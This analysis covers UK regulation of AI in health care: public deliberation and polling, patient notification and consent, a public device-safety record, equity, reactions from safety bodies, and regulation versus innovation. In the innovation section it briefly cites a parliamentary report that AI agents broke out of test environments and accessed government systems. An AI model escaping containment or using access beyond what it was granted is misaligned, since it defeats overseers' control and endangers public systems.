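A much smaller exercise gives the most detailed account of what people want from regulation. *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) combines polling with workshops that the Health Foundation ran with the research company Ipsos. The 78 workshop participants (75 in the government's June summary) came from Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York.

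The workshops were *deliberative*, meaning participants learned about the subject and discussed it before reaching a view. They attended three, partly online and partly in person. Experts briefed them, and they looked at real uses of AI and different ways of regulating it. They then discussed what regulation should aim for, how to weigh accuracy against speed and equity, and what would make them trust a regulator.

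The study ended with five principles, and the MHRA listed four of them in its announcement:

- Accuracy matters most to the public.
- AI needs human oversight.
- The rules should be proportionate to the risk.
- No group should get worse care because of AI.

Participants also wanted regulators to keep monitoring AI after launch and to be able to step in when problems emerged, according to Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities*.

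They valued speed as a way to cut waiting times, but only once accuracy and oversight were assured. They accepted lighter rules for administrative tools, provided that every use still had robust oversight. Current law does not meet that condition, because an AI scribe that only takes notes is outside device law altogether.

The workshops have some limits as a guide to UK opinion. No participants came from Scotland or Northern Ireland. Representatives of the Commission could watch the in-person sessions, which let commissioners hear people's reasons directly. They also helped design the research, so the body that would use the findings had some influence over the questions.

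### What the polls add

Ipsos polled 2,214 UK adults in December 2025 through its KnowledgePanel. Ipsos recruits the panel's more than 25,000 members from randomly chosen addresses, so the panel is less likely to consist of people who enjoy taking surveys. With this sample size, a result near 50% has a random error of about two percentage points either way.

The Health Foundation developed some of the poll's questions with the MHRA. The poll asked how acceptable people found various uses of AI with and without human oversight, how safe AI needed to be, and what regulation should prioritise. The UK government's summary of the results mostly leaves out percentages and the exact wording of questions, so it shows which uses people preferred but not by how much.

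More than a quarter of people did not know where the NHS used AI. Support was highest for administrative tasks and lowest for triage and prioritisation, where AI helps decide who is seen first. Removing human oversight made every use less acceptable, especially the riskier clinical ones. In regulation, people prioritised patient safety, accountability and explainability over innovation, speed and economic benefit.

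The Health Foundation's *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026) reports a larger survey, which found that 55% of the public thought technology improved the quality of care. The survey used an opt-in online panel, added extra people at risk of digital exclusion, and weighted the answers to match the census. People were more cautious about AI. Clinical Services Journal's *Public back new NHS App functions, but many remain cautious about AI* reports that 38% thought AI would improve care and 19% thought it would make care worse, while more than four in ten chose neither answer. Asked about a proposed AI "Doctor in Your Pocket" for non-urgent problems, 49% said they would use it and 32% said they would not.

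Poll respondents have only a few seconds to answer a question about AI triage, even if they have never heard of it. The 78 workshop participants could ask an expert what it was and change their minds, so their answers are better evidence of what people would think if they understood the choice. But 78 people are too few to show how common an opinion is, which polls can do, and different experts or examples might have led the participants to different conclusions.

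The poll and the workshops also produced different standards for accuracy. Many people in the poll thought AI should be at least as safe as the best healthcare professionals, while a minority thought it would never be safe enough. Workshop participants generally expected AI to be at least as good as the relevant clinician would be with enough time. Suppose a radiologist with enough time typically finds 85% of cancers on a set of X-rays, and the best radiologist in the country finds 93%. Software that found 88% would meet the workshops' standard but not the poll's. The workshops' standard is probably better for regulators, because most patients' X-rays are not read by the best radiologist in the country.

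Both methods found strong support for human oversight, although the evidence that clinicians reliably catch an AI's mistakes is weak. Both also found that people put safety before speed, but that preference may be weaker when people actually face a wait. In King's College London's *Use of AI in healthcare*, a separate poll of 2,093 adults in March 2026, one in seven people said they had used an AI chatbot instead of contacting a GP or another NHS service, which meant accepting advice that no clinician had checked. A quarter of them gave long NHS waits as a reason (King's Health Partners, 2026).

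### Being told, agreeing and refusing

The MHRA says that the recommendations include a "new expectation to be informed" and a proportionate way of keeping patients informed as AI becomes more common in the NHS. An expectation is weaker than a legal right, and telling patients about AI does not necessarily give them a choice. Three different arrangements are possible:

- A patient is *informed* if she knows that the hospital is using AI and what it is for.
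- She gives *consent* if the hospital has to wait for her agreement before using it.
- She can *refuse* if she can say no and still receive care in another way.

Existing law covers some of this. An adult who is able to make the decision can refuse treatment, and a 2015 Supreme Court judgment requires doctors to tell patients about a treatment's significant risks and any reasonable alternatives. It is unclear whether that duty extends to the software a radiologist uses to read a scan. Data protection law requires hospitals to explain how they use personal data, usually in a privacy notice that few patients read. It also lets people ask for a human to intervene when a computer alone has made a significant decision about them.

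Patients have a well-established right to refuse a scan, but they generally cannot insist that the hospital perform it in a particular way, so refusing the AI might mean going without the scan. For patients to have a real choice, the hospital needs to keep an alternative without AI available, with enough staff to provide it.

Some people asked the Commission for a choice about the use of AI in their care. National Voices, a coalition of charities, held workshops with groups that often struggle to be heard, and participants wanted to be able to speak to a person and to opt out where necessary. People who sent questions to the Commission's public webinar also asked about opting in and out. In the call for evidence, HTN reported, patients asked for consent, while professionals wanted a proportionate approach to explaining AI. In its announcement, the MHRA promises that patients will know more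 but does not mention a right to refuse.

### Notification in three kinds of care

What a patient can usefully do with the information depends on how the hospital or GP is using AI.

| Use | When to tell the patient | What she could do | How easily she could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note-taking | Before the conversation | Read the note and correct it | Easily, because the doctor can type |
| Scan triage | In the appointment letter, or afterwards in an emergency | Ask whether a radiologist has read the scan | With difficulty, because her scan might wait longer |
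| Treatment advice | While discussing the treatment | Mention facts the software may lack | Only if the doctor has not yet seen the advice |

**Note-taking.** A GP who took 30 seconds to explain an AI scribe to each of 30 patients a day would spend 15 minutes doing so, which could be much of the time the scribe saved. A text message sent with the appointment could cover most of the explanation, so the GP would only need to ask whether the patient objects.

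Telling patients that software wrote their notes can also make the notes safer, because it gives them a reason to read the summary. A patient may notice, for example, that it leaves out her reaction to penicillin. But many patients won't read their notes, so practices would still need to check samples themselves. Participants in research on NHS scribes asked for audits and spot checks, according to Digital Health's *NHS AI scribe rollout should include national oversight, report finds*.

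Suppose a radiologist reads brain scans within 15 minutes if software has flagged possible bleeding, while other scans can wait four hours. If a patient with a bleed had refused the software, her scan would wait with the others. Her refusal would be informed only if the hospital had explained that risk to her.

Many patients who need an urgent brain scan are too ill to take part in that conversation. The hospital could put a notice in the department and mention the software in the discharge letter, but neither would give the patient a choice at the time. People in the Ipsos poll found triage one of the least acceptable uses of AI, and it is also among the hardest to refuse. People might be more reassured to know that a radiologist still reads every scan and that the software only changes the order in which they are read.

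**Treatment advice.** In Medical Protection's warfarin case, the GP could have told the patient that software had suggested the higher dose, and which facts it had used. The patient might then have pointed out that those facts did not include her recent illness. She could also have asked what the GP would have prescribed without the software.

Telling the patient has the clearest value here, because she has to agree to the treatment anyway. Refusing the AI is more complicated, because the GP cannot easily ignore the recommended dose once he has seen it. He would have to ask her before opening the tool.

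#### When a notice is worth giving

If every NHS letter contained a paragraph about AI, patients would soon stop reading it, just as most people ignore cookie notices. American guidance for patients, the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Patient Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), says that patients have a right to know when their care involves generative AI, but that telling them may become less necessary as these tools become routine.

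Whether to tell a patient about an AI tool should depend on whether it could change what happens to her and whether she could do anything with the information. How common the tool is seems a poor test, because a tool in every GP practice can still recommend the wrong dose. A scanner that uses AI to sharpen its images might need only a line on the hospital's website, while a tool that recommends treatment would need a conversation with the patient. This approach would also fit the Health Foundation's survey, in which people particularly wanted to know about AI in higher-risk care.

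### A public record of device safety

The Commission recommended that anyone should be able to search easily for safety information, including adverse incidents, about a specific AI device. The MHRA said this would build on its interactive Drug Analysis Profiles, which show the suspected side effects reported for each medicine.

As with Yellow Card reports, the number of incidents means little unless people know how much hospitals use each product. Suppose Product A has 20 reports from 4 million X-rays and Product B has two from 100,000. A has five reports per million X-rays and B has 20, but a patient who saw only the number of reports would probably think B was safer.

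The medicines profiles have a similar weakness, since a report does not prove that the medicine caused the problem. Software also changes much more often than a pill. Ten reports about a version that the company replaced last year say little about the current version. A useful entry would therefore include:

- the product's intended purpose and current version
- the number of hospitals and patients using each version
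- test results, with separate figures for different groups of patients
- reported incidents, marked to show which ones an investigation has confirmed
- safety notices and what the company did about them

Without these details, the record might be no more useful than the American incident database, which is public but which researchers found insufficient for judging whether AI devices are safe.

Patients could use the record only if they knew what to look up. A letter stating that "this hospital uses AI to help read scans" does not identify a product. It would have to name the product, or the hospital could publish a list of the AI devices it uses with a link to each entry. A search covering only medical devices would also leave out plain AI scribes and general-purpose chatbots, which may be the AI products patients meet most often.

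Hospitals, journalists, researchers and patient charities would probably use the record more than patients would. Few patients will compare X-ray software before an appointment, and they can rarely choose which product a hospital uses. Before signing a contract, a small hospital could check whether others had reported problems, and a charity could notice that a product had no results for the people it represents.

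Publication might also discourage reporting, because a company that investigates every complaint will have a longer list of incidents than one that ignores them. The MHRA could reduce this problem by showing how quickly each company investigated and corrected faults. It would have to remove details that could identify a patient, which is harder for rare diseases.

### A say in how the NHS uses AI

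The MHRA says on its explanatory page for the public that the recommendations could keep people "at the heart of decisions" and strengthen their opportunities to raise concerns and have a say in how AI is used. HTN reports that the Commission also wanted more public engagement and products designed around the people who use them.

A patient's say in her own treatment depends mostly on the conversation with her doctor. To influence what a hospital buys, patients would need something like a patient panel that meets before the hospital signs a contract.

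A panel could help with questions that accuracy tests cannot settle. For example, a hospital might be able to set its software to find 95 of every 100 cancers and send 400 healthy people for another scan, or to find 90 and send 150. Engineers can calculate those figures, but they have no special authority to decide whether finding five more cancers justifies 250 more unnecessary scans. Patients who have waited anxiously for a scan result, or whose cancer was found late, have relevant experience of these harms.

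The panel would also need to see the monitoring results for any software it approved, or it could not tell whether its decision had been a good one. National Voices' participants wanted governance to be shared and independent, and involving patients only once would not achieve that.

### Fairness as part of safety

According to HTN, the Commission wanted regulation to treat health equity as "a critical aspect of safety and performance". A device that works well on average but fails in one group, even a small one, therefore has a safety problem. The healthcare professionals who met the MHRA took the same view of bias. The MHRA's *Shaping the future of healthcare* (2026) describes these meetings, which involved 117 people from more than 30 organisations.

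The workshops' principle that no group should get worse care because of AI could mean worse than the group gets now or worse than other groups get. Suppose new software raises the share of melanomas found on lighter skin from 90% to 94% and leaves the figure for darker skin at 85%. Nobody gets worse care than before, but the gap grows from five percentage points to nine. A regulator would allow the software under the first reading but might block it under the second. Blocking it would deny patients with lighter skin a benefit without helping anybody else, so it might be sensible to allow the software and require a plan to improve the results for darker skin.

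#### Finding unequal performance

Suppose an AI scribe leaves out something important in 2% of notes for most patients and in 6% for patients who speak through an interpreter. A reviewer would need to check about 380 notes from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

If 5% of patients used an interpreter, a company that checked 300 randomly chosen notes a month would see only about 15 from that group and would need roughly two years to reach 380. It could finish in a few months by choosing more notes from consultations with an interpreter.

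The reviewer also has to know which patients belong to each group. Hospitals usually record a patient's age, sex and ethnicity, but rarely their accent or exact skin tone. Recording these details too would make bias easier to find, but some patients may not want to share them.

People's reluctance to share data can affect the fairness of AI. In the King's College London poll, 49% of men and 32% of women were comfortable with the NHS using their data to train AI if the data could not identify them. If a developer approached equal numbers of men and women and used only the records of those who were comfortable, women would make up about 40% of the training set. This imbalance is not a good reason to override people's wishes. Developers could recruit more women, give their records more weight in training, or explain the safeguards better. They should also test the finished product separately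 on women.

#### Unequal access

An accurate product can still make care less equal. Suppose patients wait an average of 10 days for a GP appointment before their practice introduces an AI booking system. Afterwards, the 80% who use the app wait 6 days and the 20% who telephone wait 11. The average wait falls to 7 days, so the practice may regard the system as a success even though the people who telephone are worse off.

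Checks under device law would not necessarily reveal this, because the software might have sorted every request correctly. The practice would have to compare waiting times for people who did and did not use the app. Unpaid carers in the National Voices workshops worried about this kind of two-tier service, and wanted practices to keep other routes open for people with complex needs or limited internet access.

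Letting patients refuse AI could create the same problem if those who refuse have to wait longer. The Health Foundation found that women, younger adults and people on low incomes were less positive about technology and AI in healthcare. Only 40% of people in households where the main earner was unemployed or in casual work thought technology improved care, compared with 55% of the public overall. If these groups refused AI more often and the alternative was slower, they would get worse care even though everyone appeared to have the same choice.

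### How the Commission consulted seldom-heard groups

National Voices held its three workshops with 11 people aged 16 to 25, nine unpaid carers and six people with a learning disability. Charities that already worked with the participants helped run the two-hour sessions, which the organisers adapted to each group. The participants, who were paid, discussed AI scribes, AI for triage and booking, and AI for diagnosis.

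The groups agreed that AI should support clinicians and that safety came before speed, but they emphasised different risks. People with a learning disability set "red lines" around high-stakes decisions and demanded a much lower rate of error. Young people worried about undisclosed use of AI and about an overstretched health service taking shortcuts. Carers doubted that AI could understand the emotional side of a patient's situation, and disagreed among themselves about how much delay they would accept for more reassurance.

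Across the groups, people cared more about knowing who was accountable for harm than about getting a technical explanation of how the AI worked. People with a learning disability also asked for simple consent processes in plain language. A short statement of what the AI does, who checks it and whom to contact about a mistake would therefore be more useful to them than a long leaflet about how a model was trained.

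Six people can raise a problem that a survey of 8,000 people did not cover, but too few took part to show how common it is among people with a learning disability. None of the three groups was specifically for people who need an interpreter, people from ethnic minorities or older people. Holding the workshops online made it easier for carers to attend but harder to include people without internet access, who are among those most likely to lose out from an app-based service.

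The Commission published an easy read version of its final report, with short sentences and pictures, so that more people could find out what it had recommended. The NHS could repeat the National Voices workshops locally. For example, a hospital planning to introduce an AI booking system could invite a dozen patients who rarely use apps to try it, then change it before everyone else has to use it.

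## How patient safety bodies and health think tanks responded

Organisations that investigate patient harm, represent patients or oversee health professionals mostly welcomed the Commission's report. The Health Foundation, the Commission's research partner, raised the most serious doubt, questioning whether the NHS was equipped to carry out the proposals.

### How close the respondents were to the Commission

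Several of the organisations that welcomed the report had helped with it. The MHRA's announcement included nine comments under the heading "Additional supportive quotes", which was unlikely to include critics. In one, the Royal College of Pharmacy said the recommendations aligned closely with principles it had put to the Commission, so its approval partly shows that the Commission had listened to it.

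The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety problems in England, published its view separately from the announcement, in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026). The Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the professional regulators, commented both in the announcement and in *PSA welcomes National AI Commission report* (2026).

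| Organisation | Part in the Commission's work | In the MHRA's announcement? |
|---|---|---|
| Health Foundation | Research partner, and its chief executive was a commissioner | Yes |
| Health Research Authority | Worked closely with the Commission throughout | Yes |
| Professional Standards Authority | Contributed, drawing on a workshop it had run | Yes |
| HSSIB | Mentions none in its statement | No |

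HSSIB's support is probably the best evidence of what an outside safety expert would think. All four organisations responded on the day of publication, and three said they would now consider the recommendations. Their statements welcome the 44 proposals more than they assess them individually. An organisation close to the Commission had reason to be polite, so its criticism is more informative than its praise.

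Radiologists and a monitoring firm also welcomed the report, as did Cambridge academics in ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). Medical Protection regretted the lack of proposals on product liability.

### HSSIB's case for human factors

*Human factors* is the study of how people, tasks and equipment interact, and how to design work to make mistakes less likely. The Commission recommended that the MHRA give manufacturers guidance on applying it when they develop, design and test software and AI devices. Rosie Benneyworth, HSSIB's interim chief executive, singled out this recommendation for support.

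Suppose a company tests an AI scribe with one doctor and one patient in a quiet room, and it works well. A hospital then uses it on a ward round, where a consultant and her team see 20 patients in two hours. At one bed, a nurse mentions that the man in the next bed is allergic to penicillin. The scribe transcribes every word correctly but puts the allergy in the wrong patient's note. A trainee approves all 20 notes after lunch and no longer remembers who said what.

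A more accurate model might not prevent this error. It would probably help more if the software prompted the doctor to confirm the patient's name before each recording, and the trainee approved each note before the team moved on. A company would be more likely to think of those changes if it had watched a ward round.

The MHRA already has general human factors guidance for makers of devices in every class, as Brennan (2017) reported in *UK's MHRA Unveils Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices*. New guidance would need to address problems more typical of AI, such as automation bias. Researchers have started on this. A guide with seven recommendations, described by TU Dresden (2026), advises manufacturers to define who will use an AI device, in what setting, and which tasks the person and the software will each do.

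The guidance should recognise the limits of testing with users. American regulators suggest that a final test include at least 15 people from each group of users. If a confusing screen would cause one user in five to make a mistake, the chance that at least one of 15 people makes it is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or about 96%. If the screen would mislead one user in 50, the chance falls to about 26%. An hour-long test also cannot show whether doctors will still read the notes carefully after six months, so companies would have to study users again after sale.

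### An investigation into scribes in hospitals

HSSIB had recently begun investigating AI scribes in hospitals when the Commission reported. HSSIB chose them as an example of a technology that is spreading quickly while its effects on safety are "not fully understood".

HSSIB investigates care, so the investigation could examine the effects of AI scribes that device law doesn't cover. HSSIB does not assign blame or liability, and the law generally protects what staff tell its investigators. A doctor may therefore be more willing than in a negligence case to admit approving notes without reading them.

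Organisations that receive HSSIB's recommendations must reply, but HSSIB cannot make them comply. Hospitals are buying scribes before HSSIB has reported. Das-Gupta and Begley write in *Aligning vision and reality* that their south London health innovation network is supporting four hospital trusts in England's largest purchase and rollout of the technology. A trust signing a contract now could require the supplier to make reasonable changes if HSSIB finds a safety problem.

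### What patient groups had asked for

Healthwatch England, the public body that represents people who use health and social care, published a poll about AI scribes in July 2026. According to Healthcare Management's *Eight in ten people want right to give consent*, 89% of people did not know whether anyone had used a scribe in their NHS appointments in the past year. Under NHS guidance, staff do not have to ask for consent, because scribes support a patient's direct care, but services should tell people when they use one.

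Patients may not see the information a service publishes about its use of AI. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) includes an account from a patient who felt "violated" on discovering that a GP had used a scribe. The surgery's website explained how to opt out, but nobody mentioned it at the appointment. Had the patient known about the scribe, they would have kept some things from the GP, which could have made care less safe.

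People's comfort with scribes depended heavily on the subject of the conversation. Nearly half (48%) were comfortable with one during a routine check such as a blood pressure reading, compared with 29% for sexual health, 28% for mental health and 23% for domestic abuse. Asking for consent only at the start of an appointment does not work well, because the subject can change. A woman may agree to the scribe for a blood pressure check and then tell the nurse that her partner hits her. The nurse needs to be able to pause the scribe and delete what it has recorded, and should offer to do so without being asked.

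The Commission proposed an expectation that patients be informed, which would not give people the right to consent that most of them wanted. About 11% wanted to be able to opt out rather than give consent at every appointment.

The Patients Association, a charity, had asked for a public list of approved AI tools that explained what each one does, what its maker tested it for and what its limitations are. Digital Health's *Patients call for transparency around the use of AI in healthcare* reports that 71% of the 243 people surveyed by the charity thought it very important that patients know when AI is used in their care. The Commission's public search tool for safety information could meet much of the charity's request if its entries included test results as well as incidents.

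Patient Safety Learning (2026), another charity, told the MHRA in February that safety had to be "hardwired" into how the NHS introduces AI. Its October news item, *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), reports the government's acceptance without comment.

### Research or ordinary care

The HRA described the boundaries between research, innovation and clinical care as "increasingly blurred". Those boundaries usually determine whether a hospital needs an ethics committee's approval.

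Broadly, a project is research if it aims to produce knowledge that applies beyond the service being studied. Randomly assigning patients to different kinds of care is another sign that a project is research. The table shows how these tests apply to chest X-ray software.

| What the hospital does | Probably research? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the software on last year's X-rays before deciding whether to buy it | No | It wants to know about its own service |
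| Checks every month that the software still finds 95% of cancers | No | It compares the software with a set standard |
| Uses the software for a random half of patients and compares the results | Yes | Chance decides who gets it, and the results may apply elsewhere |
| Tries an uncertified version on patients for the manufacturer | Yes | The manufacturer needs the evidence to get the product certified |

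The Commission's proposals would create more cases that are hard to classify as research or monitoring. Suppose ten hospitals pool their monthly checks of cancer-detection software, notice that it misses more cancers in women, and want to find out why. If their investigation counts as research, they might have to wait for approval before looking into a problem they have already found. But a company could avoid ethical review by calling its study "monitoring" if such work never counts as research. A sensible rule might let hospitals analyse results they already hold, but require approval before they change anyone's care in order to learn more.

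The HRA said the Commission had recognised its role in helping organisations understand the requirements. The HRA promises clearer guidance and better processes in its new two-year plan, and it will work with the MHRA to connect their separate approval routes. Worked examples would probably help hospitals more than another definition, because the hard part is applying the definition to software that keeps changing.

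### One tool and several professional regulators

The Professional Standards Authority oversees the ten organisations that regulate health professionals in the UK and social workers in England. Melanie Venables, its policy director, said that confidence in AI depends partly on "consistency in expectations about how it is used".

A doctor, a nurse, a pharmacist and a physiotherapist at one GP practice might all use the same AI tool to assess back pain, but they answer to four different regulators. If only the nursing regulator expected its members to record why they had followed the tool's advice, similar mistakes could be judged differently. The tool might miss spinal infections in two patients, one seen by the nurse and the other by the physiotherapist. If neither clinician had recorded their reasons, only the nurse might be criticised for it. The practice would also have to train its staff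 in different rules for the same tool.

The regulators could agree on a common core of rules, such as when to tell patients about AI and what professionals should record after disagreeing with it. Other rules can differ, because pharmacists and surgeons do different work. The authority can bring the regulators together and audit their performance, but each regulator writes its own standards.

The authority had prepared for this in February by running a workshop with the University of Bristol to find out where patients, regulators and voluntary registers needed more clarity. Voluntary registers cover people such as counsellors, whose profession the law does not regulate. A counsellor who objects to a register's rules on AI can leave the register and keep working, so coordination will have less effect in these professions.

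The Professional Standards Authority's *Response to the call for evidence by the National Commission* (2026) also urged the Commission to focus more on health inequalities. In their foreword, published by the MHRA, the commissioners ask people to view "every single one" of the recommendations in terms of its effect on everyone. The authority did not return to the subject in its September statement, so it is hard to tell whether it was satisfied.

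### Whether the NHS has the capacity

Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation called the recommendations an important step, but said the real test was whether the NHS had the capacity, skills and systems to use AI "at the scale now needed". She told Healthcare Management that policymakers now needed to "strengthen the infrastructure". Dixon was a commissioner herself, so she had no obvious reason to overstate how hard the proposals would be to carry out.

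Her three requirements address different problems. A hospital lacks capacity if its staff have no time to check an update, skills if nobody there can interpret the results, and systems if its computers do not keep the AI's original answers. Extra money could pay for overtime within weeks, but training a specialist or replacing a records system can take years.

To take an invented example, if a hospital trust uses 20 AI products, each updated four times a year, and checking each update takes three days, the trust would need 240 days of work a year. That is slightly more than one full-time employee can provide. About 200 trusts would need nearly 220 specialists between them.

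Trusts could manage with far fewer specialists if they shared the work. If they used 100 different products in total, a central team of about 18 people could spend ten days testing each update. Each trust could then spend half a day confirming that the update worked with its own equipment, which would take about 36 more people across the country. Together, that would be about 55 specialists instead of 220. The capacity the NHS needs therefore depends on how it organises the checks, as well as on how much AI it buys.

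AI may save staff time, but hospitals cannot easily use that time for monitoring. If an AI scribe saves each of 50 doctors ten minutes a day, the hospital gains more than eight hours of doctors' time, but those hours are scattered across dozens of clinics and cannot substitute for a data analyst.

*Regulating AI in healthcare*, an article from the medical publisher BMJ Group that predates the Commission's report, similarly questions whether regulators' capacity and infrastructure can keep pace as the NHS moves from small pilots to using AI across the whole system. It also points out that a trial may fix staffing levels in advance, which a busy hospital cannot do.

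The capacity objection is strong, but it is mainly an argument for funding and shared services. Hospitals already use AI, and rejecting the Commission's proposals would leave them with the same shortage of staff and less help managing it.

### Principles and delivery

None of these organisations argued that one assessment before sale was enough, or that manufacturers alone should be responsible for keeping AI safe. This agreement was easy to reach because nobody had yet had to pay for the changes or give up any authority.

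The respondents can do some of the remaining work themselves. The HRA can publish its guidance, and the professional regulators can agree on common expectations without waiting for a new law. The shortage of staff and systems is harder to fix because only the government and the NHS can fund them, and the September statements from HSSIB, the HRA and the Professional Standards Authority contain no estimate of the cost. Better delivery would not resolve the dispute over consent, because most people in Healthwatch England's poll wanted a right to decide, whereas the Commission offered them information.

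## Whether regulation slows or helps innovation

The MHRA describes the Commission's mission as helping patients benefit from safe AI while creating a "globally competitive regulatory environment" that attracts investment. People who share both aims disagree about how rules affect those aims. The Commission and some Cambridge academics think good regulation makes hospitals willing to use AI. Companies complain that repeated checks and unpredictable delays keep useful products from patients. Others fear that a regulator under pressure to act quickly will let harmful products through.

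### Trust as a condition of adoption

The University of Cambridge's AI programme, ai@cam, called the choice between regulating AI and innovating with it a "false dichotomy" in an essay on the Commission's report. It argued that much of the innovation people hope for cannot happen without trustworthy institutions to regulate, evaluate and deploy AI. Neil Lawrence, who leads ai@cam, was also a commissioner, so the essay is closer to the Commission's own case than to an independent assessment.

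Regulation may help innovation because a hospital cannot easily tell a good product from a bad one before buying it. Suppose ten X-ray tools are on sale. Five would each benefit a hospital by £200,000, and the other five would each cost it £300,000 in missed diagnoses and wasted time, but all ten look equally good in a sales presentation. A tool chosen at random would lose the hospital £50,000 on average, so a careful hospital buys none, and the makers of the good tools sell nothing. If an assessor kept four of the five bad tools off the market, a random choice among the remaining six would gain the hospital about £117,000 on average. The economist George Akerlof described the same problem in 1970, using the example of second-hand cars.

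Regulation can increase adoption by building trust only if the assessor can recognise bad tools, hospitals believe the assessor, and distrust is what stops them from buying. There is some evidence for the last condition. The research report by the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare found that uncertainty about responsibility and liability was a significant barrier to adoption. Stephen Harden of the Royal College of Radiologists said in the MHRA's September announcement that gaps in the regulatory framework had kept AI from fulfilling its potential. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) similarly concluded that AI in general will not spread through the economy if people do not trust it, and that recent incidents, in which AI agents broke out of test environments and accessed government systems, had damaged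 that trust.

But people also adopt AI that no regulator has approved. AI scribes have spread through general practice even though many are not covered by medical device law, and some patients already consult chatbots instead of a GP. Trust in a regulator probably matters more for a tool that influences diagnosis, because its mistakes are more serious and harder for the user to notice.

Trust can also be misplaced. ai@cam warned that a "human in the loop" can become a superficial safeguard if the AI has in practice already made the decision. A rule that a clinician must approve every AI recommendation might therefore reassure patients and increase sales without making anyone much safer.

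### What industry wants

The trade bodies that commented on the Commission's work mostly asked for clearer, more predictable rules rather than fewer. ABHI wanted clearer pathways "from regulation through to adoption". Emma Lawrence of the BioIndustry Association, which represents biotechnology companies, said innovators needed "clear, safe and predictable routes to market", with safeguards introduced at the right time. Some companies went further in the call for evidence, and one industry organisation, quoted in the MHRA's summary, warned that "excessively burdensome frameworks" could hold back AI that would significantly benefit patients.

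Predictability can matter more than average speed, especially to a small company. A company with enough money to last 14 months can survive an assessment that always takes 12. If the assessment is equally likely to take six months or 18, the average is still 12, but the company has a 50% chance of running out of money before it can sell anything. Fees are a smaller problem. According to HTN's *MHRA CEO presents evidence and recommendations on personalised medicine and AI*, the MHRA charges £987 for an hour's advice about a device. A month's delay would probably cost most companies much more.

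techUK was most concerned about duplication within the NHS. It asked for a "simplified 'front door'" to the various regulators, and for a way to reuse checks so that one assessment would open the way to other NHS organisations. Its model was the Innovator Passport, a government scheme meant to spare companies from proving the same things to each trust. It also wanted clearer rules on liability.

The case for removing a check depends on whether it would find anything. If one trust has already examined how a supplier stores patients' data, a second trust will probably learn little by examining it again. But testing the same X-ray software on the second trust's machines may show that it performs worse there. A passport could sensibly cover the first kind of check and leave the second to each hospital. Companies have a reason to call both duplication, since both delay a sale.

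### Tallon's evidence to Parliament

On 30 June 2026 Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, gave evidence to a committee of peers. The transcript, the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Innovation in the NHS* (2026), sets out the four assumptions on which he thought regulation had historically rested:

- Products take a long time to develop.
- Entering the market is very expensive, costing hundreds of millions of pounds or more for a medicine.
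- A product does the same thing after approval as before it.
- Most products treat fairly common diseases.

AI is changing all four, he said. Faster and cheaper development strengthens the case for quick decisions, because a nine-month assessment adds less than 8% to the ten years a medicine might take to develop but doubles the time for software that took nine months to build. Cheaper development also allows many small companies with little experience of regulation to enter the market. The other two changes are reasons for caution, because an approval is less informative about a product that will change, and a tool for a rare disease can be tested on fewer patients.

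The assumptions also fit medicines better than devices. Device law has always covered cheap, quickly developed products such as bandages, and it has never required most of them to go through anything like the trials of a new drug. Tallon's list is therefore a better argument against regulating AI like a medicine than against the device rules that apply to it.

He expected the Commission to recommend three big changes. The first was more emphasis on monitoring products after sale. The second was regulation that considers the context as well as the product, including whether the professional understands its intended use and whether the hospital can detect a decline in performance. The third was to weigh "the risk of regulatory inaction" against the risk of action. Everybody can see the connection when the MHRA approves a product that then injures someone, but if it delays a product that would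 have found a tumour, the patient and her doctor may never know. A regulator that responds only to visible harm will therefore tend to be too slow.

Tallon added that slow approval can make care less safe, because some clinicians who cannot get a regulated tool will use a general chatbot instead. This is a good argument for approving useful tools promptly, but it doesn't justify approving weak ones, which clinicians might trust more than a chatbot because a regulator had approved them.

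He said the time the MHRA takes to decide on clinical trials had fallen from 91 days to 41. That figure does not measure how quickly AI devices reach patients, because private approved bodies, not the MHRA, assess those devices.

### The fear that speed will weaken protection

None of the main organisations that responded to the Commission in September seems to have argued that its agenda of speed and investment would weaken protection. The best-known British statement of the underlying worry is Baroness Cumberlege's 2020 review, *First Do No Harm*, which examined the harm that pelvic mesh implants and two medicines had done to thousands of women and children. Cumberlege concluded that innovation is dangerous without thorough testing before sale and long-term monitoring afterwards. Her review also led to the post of Patient Safety Commissioner, which Henrietta Hughes, the Commission's deputy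 chair, now holds. Many members of the public expressed the same concern in their answers to the call for evidence.

The argument as applied to AI has three steps. Ministers judge the regulator partly by its speed and how much investment it attracts. The regulator responds by accepting less evidence before products are sold and promising to monitor them more closely afterwards. That monitoring then turns out to be too weak to catch problems early.

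There is good evidence that the MHRA is under pressure to support growth and act quickly. The foreword to its *Response to international reliance UKCA marking and in vitro diagnostic devices consultation* presents the device reforms as a contribution to the government's "central growth agenda". Tallon repeatedly told peers that countries compete fiercely for research investment. In 2025 he had said that "we cannot afford to wait years" for AI regulation, according to Digital Health's *'We can't afford to wait years for AI regulation' says Tallon*. Most of the MHRA's funding comes from the industries it regulates. The agency plans to charge more for a few services, including scientific advice and the licensing of medicines, and to refund the increase if it misses its deadlines.

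Deadlines can affect the quality of decisions. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs the US regulator had approved shortly before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. The regulator's staff disputed the analysis. If the MHRA set similar deadlines for AI devices, it could reduce the risk by publishing safety problems alongside approval times, so that anyone could see whether devices approved faster had more problems.

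This pressure has not necessarily lowered standards, however. According to Hill Dickinson, the draft device regulations of May 2026 would tighten evidence requirements and might place some products in higher risk classes. The Commission also asked for stronger enforcement. Weak monitoring is the biggest concern, because better monitoring depends on hospital staff and data systems that the NHS does not yet have.

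### Where the delays arise

A 2025 study of the NHS by researchers at University College London, led by Angus Ramsay, suggests that slow device approval is not the main obstacle to hospitals using AI. The researchers followed a £21 million programme, begun in 2023, to bring AI for chest scans and X-rays to 66 hospital trusts. Companies could already sell the tools, but agreeing the contracts took between four and ten months longer than planned. By June 2025, about 18 months after the trusts should have signed the contracts, 23 of the 66 were still not using the tools with patients.

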